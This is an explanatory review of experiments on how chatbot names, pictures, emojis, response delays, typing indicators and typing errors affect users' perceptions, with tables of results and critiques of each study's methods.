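*Exploring the Effects of Chatbot Anthropomorphism and Human Empathy* (2025) compares emojis with a name and picture. 244 people labelled 20 images with the help of a chatbot, which was right about the first 12 and wrong about the other eight. Afterwards, it apologised and blamed poor cooling, dust and long working hours. GPT-4 wrote the chatbot's greeting and its first response to each message, but most of the conversation was scripted.

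The chatbot was either "AI-Bot-002" with a picture of a robot, or "Jamie" with a cartoon silhouette of the back of a person's head. It either used emotional language or stated the facts, with or without emojis. The researchers chose "Jamie" and the faceless picture to avoid suggesting a gender, though some participants still wrote "him" or "her".

All three features made the chatbot seem more humanlike. The table shows how much each cue raised the average rating in this experiment and the two described above, in points on a seven-point scale:

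| Experiment | Wording | Picture | Name | Emojis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | +1.07, with a name | +0.23 for a still portrait | Changed with the wording | Not tested |
| *Exploring the Effects of Chatbot Anthropomorphism and Human Empathy* | +1.44 | +0.43, with a name | Changed with the picture | +0.45 |
| Reani and colleagues | +0.29, with waiting cues | +0.20 | +0.01 | Not tested |

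Wording had the largest effect in all three studies, but the effect sizes aren't comparable because the questionnaires differed. The 2025 experiment asked participants, among other things, whether the chatbot could experience emotions. The chatbot's emotional version said it found its dusty workplace frustrating and disgusting, so participants who gave it a high rating may partly have been repeating what it had written.

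The researchers also scored how much comfort each participant offered the chatbot, from 1 to 9. They analysed logarithms of these scores, which convert back to the following typical values:

| Cue | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Human name and picture | 2.4 | 2.9 |
| Emotional language | 2.2 | 3.0 |
| Emojis | 2.2 | 3.0 |

Emojis increased comforting about as much as emotional language did. The typical score was about 4.4 with all three cues and 1.7 with none. Scores of 1 to 3 meant that the participant had ignored or denied the chatbot's feelings, so the typical participant offered little comfort when emojis were the only cue.

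Unlike the other two cues, emojis didn't significantly increase empathy. People who saw them comforted the chatbot more but didn't report much more feeling for it. One explanation is that a sad face makes the polite reply obvious, and people write it. A participant who had seen only the emojis wanted to cheer the chatbot up, but added, "I know it can't really feel emotions". It is also possible that emojis increase empathy slightly and the study was too small to detect it.

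### Faces and objects

People may also judge a chatbot's ability by its emojis. In *A Bot and a Smile*, Beattie, Edwards and Edwards (2020) asked observers to judge chat partners who either used emojis or wrote only words. The observers found the emoji users more socially attractive, more credible and more competent at communicating by computer, and rated emoji-using chatbots similarly to emoji-using humans. The study predates chatbots like ChatGPT, and it measured a narrow kind of competence. Using emojis fluently is almost by definition a skill at online chat, but it doesn't show that a chatbot can do other tasks, such as finding a missing parcel.

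Research on people at work is less favourable to emojis. *The Dark Side of a Smiley* (Glikson, Cheshin and van Kleef) reports three experiments on first impressions, in which smileys didn't make human senders seem warmer and made them seem less competent. According to a University of Ottawa summary, a positive emoji doesn't soften bad news and can make the sender seem insincere. A smiley after "We've blocked your card" would probably have the same problem, whether a person or a chatbot sent it.

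Beattie and colleagues chose smiling and frowning emojis to fit realistic conversations and didn't compare different kinds of emojis. Pescatore and Farace studied emojis of objects instead of faces. In their example, a gardening chatbot adds either a flower or an unrelated flame to its greeting. An object can illustrate the message without suggesting that the chatbot has a mood.

Their first experiment used a travel assistant and 278 people recruited through social media. The second used a health assistant and 347 British residents. Participants picked their replies from a list, so they didn't have a free conversation. The table shows average ratings out of 7:

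| Version | Travel: competence | Travel: satisfaction | Health care: satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching emojis | 5.76 | 5.75 | 4.54 |
| No emojis | 4.70 | 4.58 | 4.15 |
| Clashing emojis | 3.22 | 3.34 | 4.04 |
| Matching emojis, informal wording | Not tested | Not tested | 3.89 |

In the travel results, matching emojis raised competence and satisfaction scores by over a point compared with plain text, and clashing ones lowered both by even more. Users who see an irrelevant emoji might suspect that the software has made other mistakes.

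Pescatore and Farace's conclusion that the benefit extends to health care is doubtful. In their second experiment, which used a health assistant, matching emojis did better than clashing ones, but their advantage over plain text wasn't significant for either satisfaction (p = .056) or competence (p = .186). The setting may not be the only reason, because people also rated the health assistant's "matching" emojis as a weaker fit with the text than the travel assistant's (4.67 versus 5.62).

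Informal wording also cancelled the benefit of matching emojis in health care. Pescatore and Farace suggest that a casual tone clashes with precise, factual emojis. But they did not test an informal version without emojis, so people may simply have disliked informal wording from a health service.

### Where emojis look unprofessional

Mental health is a harder test because users want both sympathy and reliable information. In *AI chatbots in mental Health*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026) showed 394 Americans and 401 Chinese people transcripts of someone asking ChatGPT for help. Petrova (2026) describes the results in *Mental health chatbots face a cultural divide over emoji use*. Americans rated the information lower when the replies contained emojis. When the person in the transcript shared painful feelings, emojis also made Americans less willing to use such a service themselves.

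Emojis therefore had their worst effect where a designer might expect them to help. Someone in distress may see an emoji as a poor substitute for sympathy. However, participants were only reading about someone else's troubles, and a person who is actually upset might react differently.

The Chinese participants' ratings hardly changed. Lee and colleagues suggest that they may have judged the conversation as a whole rather than its details. But many of their answers were already at the top of the scale, which would hide any improvement and might hide other small differences. The Chinese transcripts were also translations of ChatGPT's English replies, so their emojis came from an English conversation. It is too early to conclude that Chinese users don't care about emojis.

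Emojis can make people less willing to use a chatbot without making them distrust it. In *Assessing the impact of emojis in personality-imbued chatbots* (2025), 153 university students tried academic advising chatbots with and without emojis. The emojis reduced students' intention to use the chatbots but didn't affect trust or how authentic the chatbots seemed.

Emojis seem most useful when they illustrate a simple message in a relaxed setting, such as a bed next to a hotel booking. They look least professional when the user needs serious advice and can't easily check it, because the chatbot's tone is then one of the few signs of quality. This interpretation is tentative because no experiment here used the same emojis in every setting. The studies also didn't vary the number of emojis, which may matter because a dozen smileys could look ridiculous where one would be harmless.

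### Names and emoji settings in current products

Companies take different approaches to naming their assistants. Bank of America calls its assistant Erica, which sounds like an employee's name. Among general assistants, Claude has a human first name, while ChatGPT's name is partly a technical abbreviation. If the result for "David" holds more widely, the choice of name probably affects branding more than how humanlike an assistant seems.

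Users have more control over emojis. In December 2025, OpenAI added settings for ChatGPT's warmth, enthusiasm, formatting and emoji use, according to Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are*. OpenAI's help page *Characteristics in ChatGPT* lists three levels for each: More, Default and Less. "More" adds slightly more emojis. "Less" allows a few in chatty replies but none in informational ones, which is roughly where the experiments suggest emojis do harm.

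OpenAI's example of "More" emojis is a set of job interview tips. It puts a magnifying glass after the advice to research the company and a microphone after the advice to practise out loud. Like the emojis that worked well for the travel assistant, these show objects that match the text, and none are faces. Warmth is a separate setting, and OpenAI's example of a warmer reply contains no emojis.

The experiments are harder to apply to ChatGPT because its users can turn emojis down. Researchers assign emojis to people who may dislike them, so the average harm in an experiment may overstate the harm among people who have chosen their own setting. The average is more relevant to the default setting, which many people probably never change.

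## Response times, typing indicators and typing errors

Alan Turing's 1950 paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* proposed testing machines through typed questions and answers. In a sample dialogue, a machine takes about 30 seconds to add 34957 and 70764, then answers 105621. The correct sum is 105721. Someone adding by hand would make this mistake if they forgot to carry a one from the tens column. A computer could give the correct sum without the pause, but the delay and the error could both make a questioner imagine a person working it out by hand.

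Researchers have since tried pauses and mistakes in chatbots. A pause can work as a social cue because people need time to read a message, make sense of it, and type and edit a reply. Someone who answers a long question at once may have barely read it. A chatbot can answer in a fraction of a second, so users can tell that nobody is typing. According to Gnewuch and colleagues, Lufthansa slowed down its chatbot Mildred after customers complained about its instant replies. The software company SysAid, by contrast, warned designers that people won't use a chatbot that isn't fast.

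A pause is also ambiguous. Users may think that someone is typing, which makes the agent seem more lifelike, or that the agent is considering their question, which makes it seem more responsive. Or they may suspect a bad connection.

### Turning a reply into a delay

Designers can delay every reply by the same amount (a static delay) or calculate a separate delay for each reply (a dynamic delay). Suppose a chatbot has a reply of 40 words and 200 characters ready to send. The rules that researchers have used would hold it back for very different times:

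| Rule | Calculation | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| 50 milliseconds per character | 200 × 0.05 seconds | 10 seconds |
| 70 words per minute | 40 ÷ 70 × 60 seconds | About 34 seconds |
| Reading difficulty | Based on the length of sentences and words | About 2.5 seconds, plus time for the user's message |
| Static delay | None | For example, 2.3 seconds |

The rule Holtgraves and Han used in 2007 to delay chatbot replies amounts to typing 240 words a minute, which is much faster than people normally type. Schanke and colleagues used a slower rule in 2021. Its speed is realistic for a good typist, but ten replies delayed this way would mean nearly six minutes of waiting.

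Gnewuch and colleagues used the third rule, which has two steps:

complexity = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

delay in seconds = 0.5 × ln(complexity + 0.5) + 1.5

The first step calculates the Flesch-Kincaid grade level, which estimates the American school grade a reader needs to understand a text. The logarithm in the second step makes the delay grow more slowly as the text gets harder. If the complexity is zero or less, there is no delay. The chatbot applies the rule to both the previous message and its own reply and adds the two delays, as if it had to read before it could type.

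If the 40-word reply has ten words per sentence and 1.5 syllables per word, its complexity is about 6 and its delay about 2.4 seconds. The worked examples published with the formula fit a slightly different one, 0.75 × (ln(complexity + 0.5) + 1.5), which gives 2.5 seconds for the same reply. In those examples, "Hi! How can I help you?" appears without delay, while the answer to a request for help with a new phone plan appears after 3.6 seconds.

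Neither version adjusts the delay for the total length of the reply. A forty-word reply in four sentences gets the same delay as a single ten-word sentence of the same difficulty, which is odd if the aim is to imitate typing.

The choice of rule may not matter much when delays are short. Gnewuch and colleagues gave 72 people this dynamic delay and 63 people a static delay of 2.3 seconds, the dynamic rule's average in a pilot study. The two groups didn't differ significantly in how fast they thought the chatbot was, how much social presence they felt or whether they intended to use it. The groups may have been too small to reveal a small difference, but a designer who wants a short delay can probably skip the formula.

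### Why the early results conflicted

Experiments from before large language models disagreed about whether delays help. The table shows four results as reported by Gnewuch and colleagues and by Kim, Shams and Kim (2025), in *From Seconds to Sentiments*:

| Study | Delays compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Moon, 1999 | 0–1, 5–10 and 13–18 seconds | The medium delay was the most persuasive |
| Holtgraves and colleagues, 2007 | 1 and 10 seconds | The faster agent seemed more conscientious and extroverted |
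| Pilot study by Gnewuch's team, 2018 | Near-instant and dynamic | The delay raised humanness, social presence and satisfaction |
| Schanke and colleagues, 2021 | Instant and 70 words per minute | The delay made the chatbot less likeable |

Some of this conflict may come from the length of the delays. The delay that worked in 2018 averaged 2.3 seconds, while the one that failed in 2021 could delay a 40-word reply by over half a minute. The studies also measured different things, and a speaker who takes ten seconds to answer might be persuasive without seeming extroverted.

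Gnewuch and colleagues proposed another explanation, that delays help people who are new to chatbots and put off people who have used them. In a laboratory experiment published in 2022, students asked a chatbot to find them a cheaper mobile phone plan. All 202 students knew it was a chatbot. It replied to 67 of them within 0.2 to 0.4 seconds and to the other 135 after an average of 2.3 seconds. The conversations were otherwise the same.

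| Average rating out of 7 | Instant | Delayed |
|---|---|---|
| Social presence: novices | 3.12 | 3.80 |
| Social presence: experienced users | 4.25 | 3.74 |
| Social presence: everyone | 3.71 | 3.76 |
| Intention to use: novices | 4.20 | 4.34 |
| Intention to use: experienced users | 4.66 | 4.58 |
| Intention to use: everyone | 4.44 | 4.47 |

The delay raised social presence by 0.68 points among novices and lowered it by 0.51 among experienced users. These effects nearly cancelled out, so researchers who ignored experience would have concluded that a delay makes no difference. A sample made up mostly of one group would have shown that group's effect instead.

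Gnewuch and colleagues explain this with expectancy violations theory. Novices know chat windows from talking to friends, who can't reply instantly, so an instant reply surprises them and makes them think about what they are dealing with. Experienced users expect a chatbot to reply instantly, so a delay surprises them.

The results only partly fit this explanation. Novices and experienced users felt about the same social presence when the chatbot delayed its replies, but experienced users felt much more than novices when it replied instantly. Expecting instant replies could explain why they didn't bother experienced users, but it doesn't easily explain why they gave those users a stronger sense of human contact than delayed replies gave novices.

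The researchers also didn't measure participants' expectations, because asking about speed beforehand would have drawn attention to it. They counted anyone who had ever used a chatbot as experienced, but more than half of these 110 people used one only once or twice a year, which gave them little basis for a firm expectation. The researchers couldn't assign experience at random, so it may reflect something else, such as technical knowledge.

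The evidence on intention to use is weaker still. Gnewuch and colleagues report that the delay indirectly raised novices' intention to use the chatbot by 0.45 points, by increasing social presence, and indirectly lowered experienced users' intention by 0.15. But novices' average intention rose by only 0.14 points, and experienced users' fell by only 0.08. A delay that makes a chatbot feel more sociable may therefore do little to make people want to use it again.

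Most people who open a chat window today have used a chatbot before, so the 2022 result, read literally, implies that artificial delays now do more harm than good. But the experienced users in that study were used to scripted chatbots, which usually replied at once. People who use language models have learned that an answer can take several seconds, and longer when the model works through a problem first. If reactions to delays depend on expectations, these users may react differently, and their expectations will change again as models get faster or take on longer tasks.

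Age may matter as well. *The effects of response time on older and young adults' interaction experience* describes a virtual companionship experiment with 160 Taiwanese adults. Younger adults preferred replies after about 3 seconds, while older adults preferred replies after 10 to 60 seconds. The study attributes this preference among older adults to cognitive comfort and a more suitable pace, though they may also have used chatbots less. Its "instant" replies were slower than the "delayed" replies in the 2022 experiment, so conclusions based on these labels mean little unless the delays are given in seconds.

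### When speed is part of the service

A delay can make a chatbot seem less useful even if it also makes it seem more humanlike. In *‘Please, Just Make Service Faster’*, Seitz and Bekmeier-Feuerhahn (2023) ran three online experiments on customer service, using videos and working chatbots. Humanlike delays made people less willing to use the chatbot, and lower perceived usefulness fully accounted for this effect in the statistical analysis. The effect was smaller among people who ascribed human traits to the chatbot.

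In customer service, people often choose a chatbot because they don't want to wait for an employee. Adding a delay to make the chatbot seem human brings back some of that wait. People who see the chatbot as more human may be more patient because they judge it as they would a busy person.

That would mean people are stricter with slow chatbots than with slow humans. But in the shoe shop chats that Lew and Walther tested, fast, contingent replies were the most credible from both humans and chatbots. They concluded that their results fitted the idea of a shared script for conversation better than expectancy violations theory. So slow replies may make a chatbot less credible for the same reason they make a human shop assistant less credible.

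### Typing indicators

When people chat by text, a typing indicator such as three moving dots helps them take turns, since they can't see each other start to type. A chatbot doesn't need to type, so its designers add the indicator to imitate a person typing.

In *The Chatbot is typing*, Gnewuch, Morana and colleagues (2018) tested two typing indicator designs online. In their preliminary results, a graphical indicator raised social presence, but only among novices. They later found the same pattern with response delays.

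An indicator may be more valuable when the wait is long. Kim and colleagues showed 214 American students a video of someone booking a hotel room through a chatbot. The chatbot replied instantly, after 5 seconds or after 20 seconds, with or without moving dots. Students then rated how satisfied they would be as the customer:

| Satisfaction out of 7 | Instant | 5 seconds | 20 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
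| No indicator | 5.67 | 5.62 | 4.40 |
| Moving dots | No significant change | No significant change | 5.45 |

A 5-second wait did no detectable harm, even without a typing indicator. A 20-second wait lowered satisfaction, but showing the indicator recovered most of the loss. Kim and colleagues attribute this to social presence, which fell during the long wait only when the indicator was missing. They think customers who sense something human are willing to wait as they would for a person.

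A simpler explanation is that the dots reassure customers that the chatbot hasn't crashed, which they may suspect after seeing nothing for 20 seconds. A loading wheel would do that too, without suggesting a person, but Kim and colleagues didn't include one, so their experiment can't separate the effect of reassurance from that of social presence. The video with the long delays also lasted three minutes, compared with 52 seconds for the instant version, and watching someone else wait in silence may be more boring than waiting for an answer you want.

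*Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (Maslych, Hmaiti and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar comparison using talking characters in virtual reality. During a delay, a character did nothing, displayed a loading icon with a sound, or made a thinking gesture and said something like "Hmm, let's see". The gesture and words made the replies seem faster, while the icon made no significant difference. This suggests that humanlike signals can make delays seem shorter, but a typing indicator's three dots may not have the same effect because they are much less expressive than a character who touches its chin and speaks.

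A typing indicator doesn't solve every problem with waiting. Maslych and colleagues cite research on chats between people in which users under time pressure became frustrated and felt their partner was less involved, even when they could see one.

The best delay may also depend on what the chatbot says. In a second experiment by Kim and colleagues, 164 students watched a customer complain to a hotel's chatbot about unexpected charges. When the chatbot solved the problem without expressing sympathy, students were more willing to use such a chatbot if it replied instantly (4.43 out of 7) than if it replied after a long delay (3.25). When it did express sympathy, they were most willing to use it if the delay was moderate. An instant "I'm so sorry" may sound automatic, because a person would need a moment to take in the complaint. The researchers measured willingness with only one question, and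 on average fewer than 30 students saw each version.

### Typing errors and visible editing

A typing error seems like good evidence of a person, because hitting a neighbouring key or typing "ht" for "th" comes from using fingers, which software doesn't have. In *Is Making Mistakes Human?*, Bührke, Brendel and colleagues (2021) therefore expected errors to make a chatbot seem more human, but thought they might also make the service less satisfying.

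In one study, 228 people booked an electric bike through a chatbot, which varied in whether it made typing errors and whether it had other humanlike features. The errors followed patterns that earlier research had found in human typing. The errors had no positive effect on how human the chatbot seemed, on social presence or on satisfaction with the service. In their comments, participants blamed the errors on the developer rather than the chatbot.

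Users who know that they are talking to a chatbot reasonably attribute its typing errors to a careless scriptwriter, so the errors don't make the chatbot itself seem more lifelike. According to Bührke and colleagues, earlier work by Westerman and colleagues (2019) found that typing errors made chatbots seem less human and made users less likely to share private information with them.

A chatbot that makes typing errors might do better if it corrected them, as people usually do. In their student project *The effect of anthropomorphism in conversational agents*, Jansen, Qui and colleagues tested a chatbot that waited before each message, sometimes left out a letter and then sent a correction. Its eight users gave it 2.25 out of 6 for feeling like a human, and eight users of a plain version gave that version 2.0, but this difference means very little with so few people. One user who saw the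 errors found it funny that there was a typo. Users of both versions complained that the chatbot ignored them when they said they weren't feeling good, a problem that more realistic typing can't fix.

For *Beyond Words*, Zhou and Hu (2024) built three agents on GPT-3.5, an earlier OpenAI language model. The first typed quickly, the second typed with hesitations, and the third hesitated and also edited its text while users watched, for example by deleting a word or replacing it with a synonym. Participants discussed their hobbies with each agent. The researchers called each agent a "partner" and didn't say whether it was human.

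| Agent | Human-likeness out of 5 | Naturalness out of 5 | People who liked it best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 2.46 | 2.91 | 3 |
| Hesitating | 1.73 | 2.27 | 2 |
| Hesitating and editing | 2.91 | 3.00 | 6 |

Zhou and Hu recommend adding self-editing to AI agents, but this is premature. The differences they found weren't statistically significant. They recruited 20 people but analysed data from only 11, mainly because others hadn't finished all three chats. If some people left because they disliked watching an agent hesitate, the results from the remaining 11 would be too favourable to self-editing.

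Participants also reacted to what the agents wrote. They complained that the hesitating agent repeated itself and lost track of the conversation, although all three agents used the same model. The researchers had limited the length of the replies and made other changes that may have left the model without access to its earlier messages. With only 11 participants, a few bad replies could easily have made one style of typing look worse than another.

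The pattern is still plausible, because an edit gives people an apparent reason for the wait, which hesitation alone does not. One participant liked that the editing agent seemed to think about its answers, but another found its imitation of human behaviour somewhat "creepy". The edits were random, so the agent could replace a good word with a worse one. Correcting a real mistake would at least show the user something useful.

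### Waiting for a language model

Research on computer systems has traditionally treated waiting as a drawback. According to common guidelines, a response within about 0.1 seconds feels immediate, people can keep their train of thought through a wait of about one second, and their attention drifts after about ten. Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, tested whether faster responses are also better with language models.

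One study analysed data from 240 American adults who used AI assistants at least once a month. Each completed three short tasks with GPT-4o, such as writing a slogan or advising a colleague who couldn't concentrate at home. The delay before the first text appeared was about 2, 9 or 20 seconds, and stayed the same for each participant. During the wait, participants saw a pulsing cursor but no "thinking" label.

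People rated the replies as less thoughtful when they came after 2 seconds (5.76 out of 7) than after 9 seconds (6.09) or 20 seconds (6.11). They also found replies more useful after 9 seconds (6.44) than after 2 (6.19). The delay didn't significantly affect trust, frustration or how clear people found the replies. It also didn't change how often people wrote to the chatbot or copied its text, so these measures don't show that they valued the slower replies more.

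Participants used the same model but wrote their own prompts, so the answers were not identical, contrary to a report in the New York University student newspaper WSN (2026). With random assignment, these differences should mostly average out. The sample isn't perfectly random, though, because the researchers excluded 63 people whose typical wait was more than 20% longer than intended. That limit allowed only 0.4 extra seconds with a 2-second delay, but 4 extra seconds with a 20-second delay. The exclusions may therefore have removed more people with slow connections from the fastest group than from the slowest.

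Of the 140 people who noticed a delay, about 31% took it as a sign that the AI was thinking or processing, and 45% said it made little or no difference. Wen Yin, one of the researchers, compared a very fast answer to advice from a friend who doesn't stop to think. This fits the questionnaire's definition of a thoughtful reply, which included taking the nuances of the task into account. A delay can therefore create a slight impression of responsiveness, even though the software would have waited just as long whatever the user wrote. However, the delay had no significant effect on ratings of whether the model had correctly understood the task.

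About 14% of those who noticed a delay suspected a technical problem, most often after long waits and when they wanted advice. One person who had waited 20 seconds wondered whether their internet connection had failed. Tan and colleagues describe moderate waits as a possible "sweet spot", but this is tentative because ratings after 9 and 20 seconds didn't differ significantly, and three delays are too few to identify the best one.

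These results seem to conflict with the 2022 experiment, in which delays put off experienced users, and with Seitz and Bekmeier-Feuerhahn's finding that delays make a chatbot less useful. The tasks probably explain part of the difference. A customer choosing a phone plan mostly wants the right information quickly, while someone who needs a slogan wants a good idea and may take a pause as a sign of effort. Participants in the 2026 experiment also had no deadline. The experiments measured different outcomes too, and a reply can seem more thoughtful without giving a stronger sense of human contact. Finally, 2 seconds was the fast condition in 2026 but close to the slow one in 2022, so neither experiment shows how current users would react to an instant answer.

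The word-by-word display of a reply is another kind of timing. Tan and colleagues displayed text at 25 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, or roughly 1,000 words a minute, which is several times faster than most people read. A 400-word answer would take about 20 seconds to appear. The researchers used this speed for everyone, so their results can't show whether word-by-word display is itself a social cue. A slower display might look more like typing, but it would also force people to read at the chatbot's pace.

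The signals chatbots show while users wait for a reply have become less humanlike. Maslych and colleagues noted in May 2025 that ChatGPT displayed a pulsing dot, Claude a pulsing star-like shape and Gemini a rotating star with progress bars. None of these imitates a person typing as clearly as the three dots in a messaging app. A "Thinking" label is more humanlike, but Tan and colleagues left it out to see how people would interpret the delay by itself.

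The closest evidence on such labels comes from *Explaining the Wait* (Zhang, Tsiakas and Schneegass, 2024), which compared a chatbot that replied almost instantly, as if retrieving a stored answer, with one that took longer to send longer replies, as if composing them. Some of the 194 participants also saw a short text explaining the speed. The researchers had chosen this text from five versions after a preliminary study with ten people.

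The explanation made the instant chatbot seem more transparent and trustworthy, but had no such effect on the delayed one. Perhaps people already had an explanation for the delay. Many of Tan and colleagues' participants assumed that the AI was thinking, so a "Thinking" label might have added little. An instant answer is harder to interpret, because it could mean that the chatbot knows the answer or that it hasn't considered the question properly. If this is right, explaining the speed may be most useful when the chatbot is fast, although current products then have the least time to display an explanation.

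## How cues work together and how they raise expectations

Chatbots rarely show one cue at a time, and users react to the combination. Suppose a bank gives its chatbot a photo of a smiling woman, but the chatbot ignores half of what customers write. The photo could improve customers' reactions, worsen them or make no difference.

Three hypotheses give different answers. If cues simply add up, the photo improves the customer's rating by the same amount whether the chatbot's answers are good or poor. If one cue can compensate for another, the photo helps most when the answers are poor, because a chatbot that answers well hardly needs it. If a mismatch does harm, the photo makes a poor chatbot seem even worse, because the customer expected more from something with a face. These invented ratings out of 7 show the three patterns:

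| Hypothesis | Poor answers, no photo | Poor answers, photo | Good answers, no photo | Good answers, photo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cues add up | 3.0 | 3.5 | 5.0 | 5.5 |
| One cue compensates | 3.0 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Mismatch does harm | 3.0 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 5.5 |

An experimenter needs all four versions to tell the hypotheses apart. Adding up and mismatch predict the same results when all the answers are good. Adding up and compensation are hard to distinguish if the experiment uses only poor answers, because both predict that the photo helps. Compensation also works in both directions, as the second row shows, where good answers add two points without a photo and only one with it.

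### Emma and ChatBotX

Araujo (2018), in *Living up to the chatbot hype*, had people ask an online shop's chatbot to change the address on a fictitious flower order. One version, called Emma, used informal language, and people began and ended the chat with words like "hello" and "goodbye". The other, called ChatBotX, used formal, computer-like language, and people began and ended the chat with commands like "start" and "quit". Neither version had a picture. The analysis covered 175 people.

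The chatbot Emma seemed more humanlike, scoring 1.17 points higher on a seven-point scale of mindful anthropomorphism and 1.39 points higher on a ten-point scale of mindless anthropomorphism. It didn't create significantly more social presence. Araujo suggests that exchanging messages in a chat window may be enough to create social presence, whatever the chatbot is called.

Name, language and greetings formed a cue bundle, so the 1.17 points can't be divided between them. The informal language may account for the whole difference. The name may even have had a slight negative effect that the language outweighed, or the two may have had an effect only in combination. A larger sample would make the total more precise but wouldn't separate the effects of the individual cues. The 2026 experiment in which the name "David" made almost no difference suggests that Emma's language mattered more than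 her name, but a name could have a different effect when the chatbot also talks like a person.

Experimenters have a practical reason to use bundles, because the number of chatbot versions needed to test every combination of cues doubles with each added cue. Two cues take four versions, three take eight, and ten take 1,024. A method that needs fewer versions is to remove one cue from the bundle and see how much of the effect remains.

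Araujo also varied the chatbot's introduction separately. Before the chat, half the participants read that they would talk to "a virtual agent", and the other half read that the agent used artificial intelligence and machine learning. The second introduction lowered ChatBotX's mindless anthropomorphism by 1.29 points and its social presence by 0.95, both out of 10, but made no significant difference to Emma's scores. As a result, Emma produced more social presence than ChatBotX only among people who had read about artificial intelligence, so the effects of the chatbot and the introduction don't simply add up.

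Araujo thinks the introduction reminded people that they were dealing with a machine, and that Emma's humanlike cues outweighed the reminder. People may instead have expected an intelligent agent to talk less stiffly than ChatBotX did. The experiment can't separate these explanations because Araujo didn't ask what people expected. If they were disappointed, the chatbot's manner was probably the reason, since 91% of participants got the address changed.

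The chatbot Emma didn't significantly improve satisfaction or attitudes towards the shop. Araujo reports that it did strengthen people's emotional connection with the shop, but this result may be due to a reporting mistake. Its standard error is less than a quarter of those for satisfaction and attitudes, although the same people answered on scales of the same length.

### Faces and attentive replies

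Go and Sundar (2019), in *Humanizing chatbots*, varied three cues separately. Their 141 participants visited an online shop to choose a digital camera for a friend's birthday. The chat agent had either a humanlike picture or a speech bubble, and a message identified it as either a person or a chatbot. Its replies had either high or low message contingency, which differed only in that high-contingency replies repeated part of what the participant had written. A human typed all the replies.

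The abstract of *Humanizing chatbots* reports that highly contingent replies made up for the impersonal look of an agent without a humanlike picture. It also reports that people expected replies to be more contingent when the agent was identified as human.

Other descriptions of the experiment disagree about the picture's effect. According to Penn State's *Adding human touch to unchatty chatbots may lead to bigger letdown*, people were disappointed by agents that had a human picture but gave less contingent replies, and responded better to equally unresponsive agents without a picture. That would be a harmful mismatch. Tsai and Chuan (2024), in *How Effective Are Anthropomorphic Chatbots?*, cite the same experiment as evidence that humanlike pictures and names can improve responses even when the messages lack contingency, which would be compensation. Both could be true of different ratings.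 The abstract links raised expectations to the label, not the picture, so the experiment is better evidence for compensation than for the idea that a human picture leads to disappointment.

The experiment is also small for such a complicated question. It split people among eight versions, with about 18 in each. Testing whether a picture's effect depends on the replies means comparing two uncertain differences, and detecting such a dependence takes roughly four times as many people as detecting an overall effect of the same size.

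Tsai and Chuan's own results at first look more like a mismatch. In late 2019, they had 168 people in Taiwan talk to a chatbot about the energy drink Red Bull. The chatbot was either "Xiao-Luo", with a cartoon human face, or "the Red Bull bot", with a picture of the product. Its messages were either plain or socially rich. The rich version asked how the user's day was going, used emojis, shared funny memes and called the user by name. The plain version asked for the user's name but didn't use it to greet them.

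When the chatbot had a human name and face, rich messages raised its perceived warmth from 3.09 to 4.46 out of 7. With a product picture instead, rich messages made no significant difference, and warmth averaged 5.33. A human face with plain messages therefore scored lowest, as the mismatch hypothesis predicts.

However, that hypothesis doesn't explain why the face still seemed to do harm when the messages were rich. It also fits badly with ratings of how exciting and entertaining the chatbot was, which averaged 3.00 for Xiao-Luo and 5.53 for the Red Bull bot. Rich messages significantly improved only the Red Bull bot's rating, from 5.13 to 5.97. Tsai and Chuan conclude that a human name and face help only when the chatbot also sends many social messages, but in their experiment the messages only reduced the harm.

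The face did make the chatbot seem more lifelike. In a preliminary test with 103 people, Xiao-Luo scored 3.94 out of 7 for being humanlike and the Red Bull bot scored 2.06. A cue can therefore make a chatbot seem both more human and less warm.

Tsai and Chuan suggest that the face led people to expect the chatbot to talk like a person, but they didn't measure expectations. They also acknowledge a simpler explanation, that the product picture tied the chatbot to the brand. On a website full of soapbox races and Red Bull commercials, a picture of the drink may seem more exciting than a generic cartoon face. Comparing both pictures with a blank icon would have shown whether the face lowered the ratings or the product raised them.

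Cues can also clash, whatever the quality of the answers. *Texting with Humanlike Conversational Agents* (Seeger, Pfeiffer and Heinzl, 2021) reports an online experiment in which nonverbal cues alone made a chatbot seem less humanlike, but made it seem more humanlike when it also had verbal cues or cues to a human identity. Perhaps a nonverbal cue such as a smiley seems friendly when the chatbot has a human name and a conversational style, but merely decorative when it is unnamed and writes impersonally.

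The effect of the nonverbal cues changed direction, which is strong evidence against the idea that cues simply add up. But this reversal isn't a general rule. In the health care experiment with "Xiaoling", a still portrait raised mindless anthropomorphism only when the wording was machine-like, so the portrait seems to have compensated for the wording. Kadambi and colleagues found no significant evidence that warmth's effect on humanlikeness depended on competence, which is consistent with cues adding up.

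Seeger and colleagues found that how humanlike a chatbot seemed also depended greatly on whether it did a computer-like or a humanlike task, and on how readily the user anthropomorphised things in general. Experiments on flower orders, cameras and energy drinks might therefore produce different results even if they used identical cues.

### Angry customers

The mismatch hypothesis matters most when a chatbot fails someone who is already annoyed. Crolic, Thomaz and colleagues (2022), in *Blame the Bot*, propose that humanlike cues then do harm in three steps:

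1. A human name, face or manner leads customers to expect a more capable chatbot, which will take action and solve their problem.
2. The chatbot performs no better than a plain one, so it falls further short of what they expected.
3. Angry customers tend to blame others and retaliate, so they punish this shortfall, while calmer customers let it pass.

In four experiments, Crolic and colleagues asked Americans recruited online to imagine a problem with a camera purchase. In the angry version of the story, customer service had also put them on hold and passed them from one employee to another. Participants then used a simulated chat, partly by choosing from menus. The plain chatbot was called "the Automated Customer Service Center", while the humanlike one was called "Jamie, the Customer Service Assistant", had a face and used "I". The researchers chose a name and faces that people had rated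 as gender-neutral. The faces also had neutral expressions, so that a smile wouldn't irritate anyone.

The table shows average ratings from angry customers. Except where noted, the chatbot left their problem unresolved and promised that an employee would contact them.

| Rating by angry customers | Plain chatbot | Humanlike chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the chat, out of 5 | 2.58 | 2.09 |
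| The company, out of 7 | 5.06 | 4.28 |
| Intention to buy the camera, out of 7 | 3.57 | 2.73 |
| The company, in a later experiment, out of 7 | 4.63 | 3.90 |
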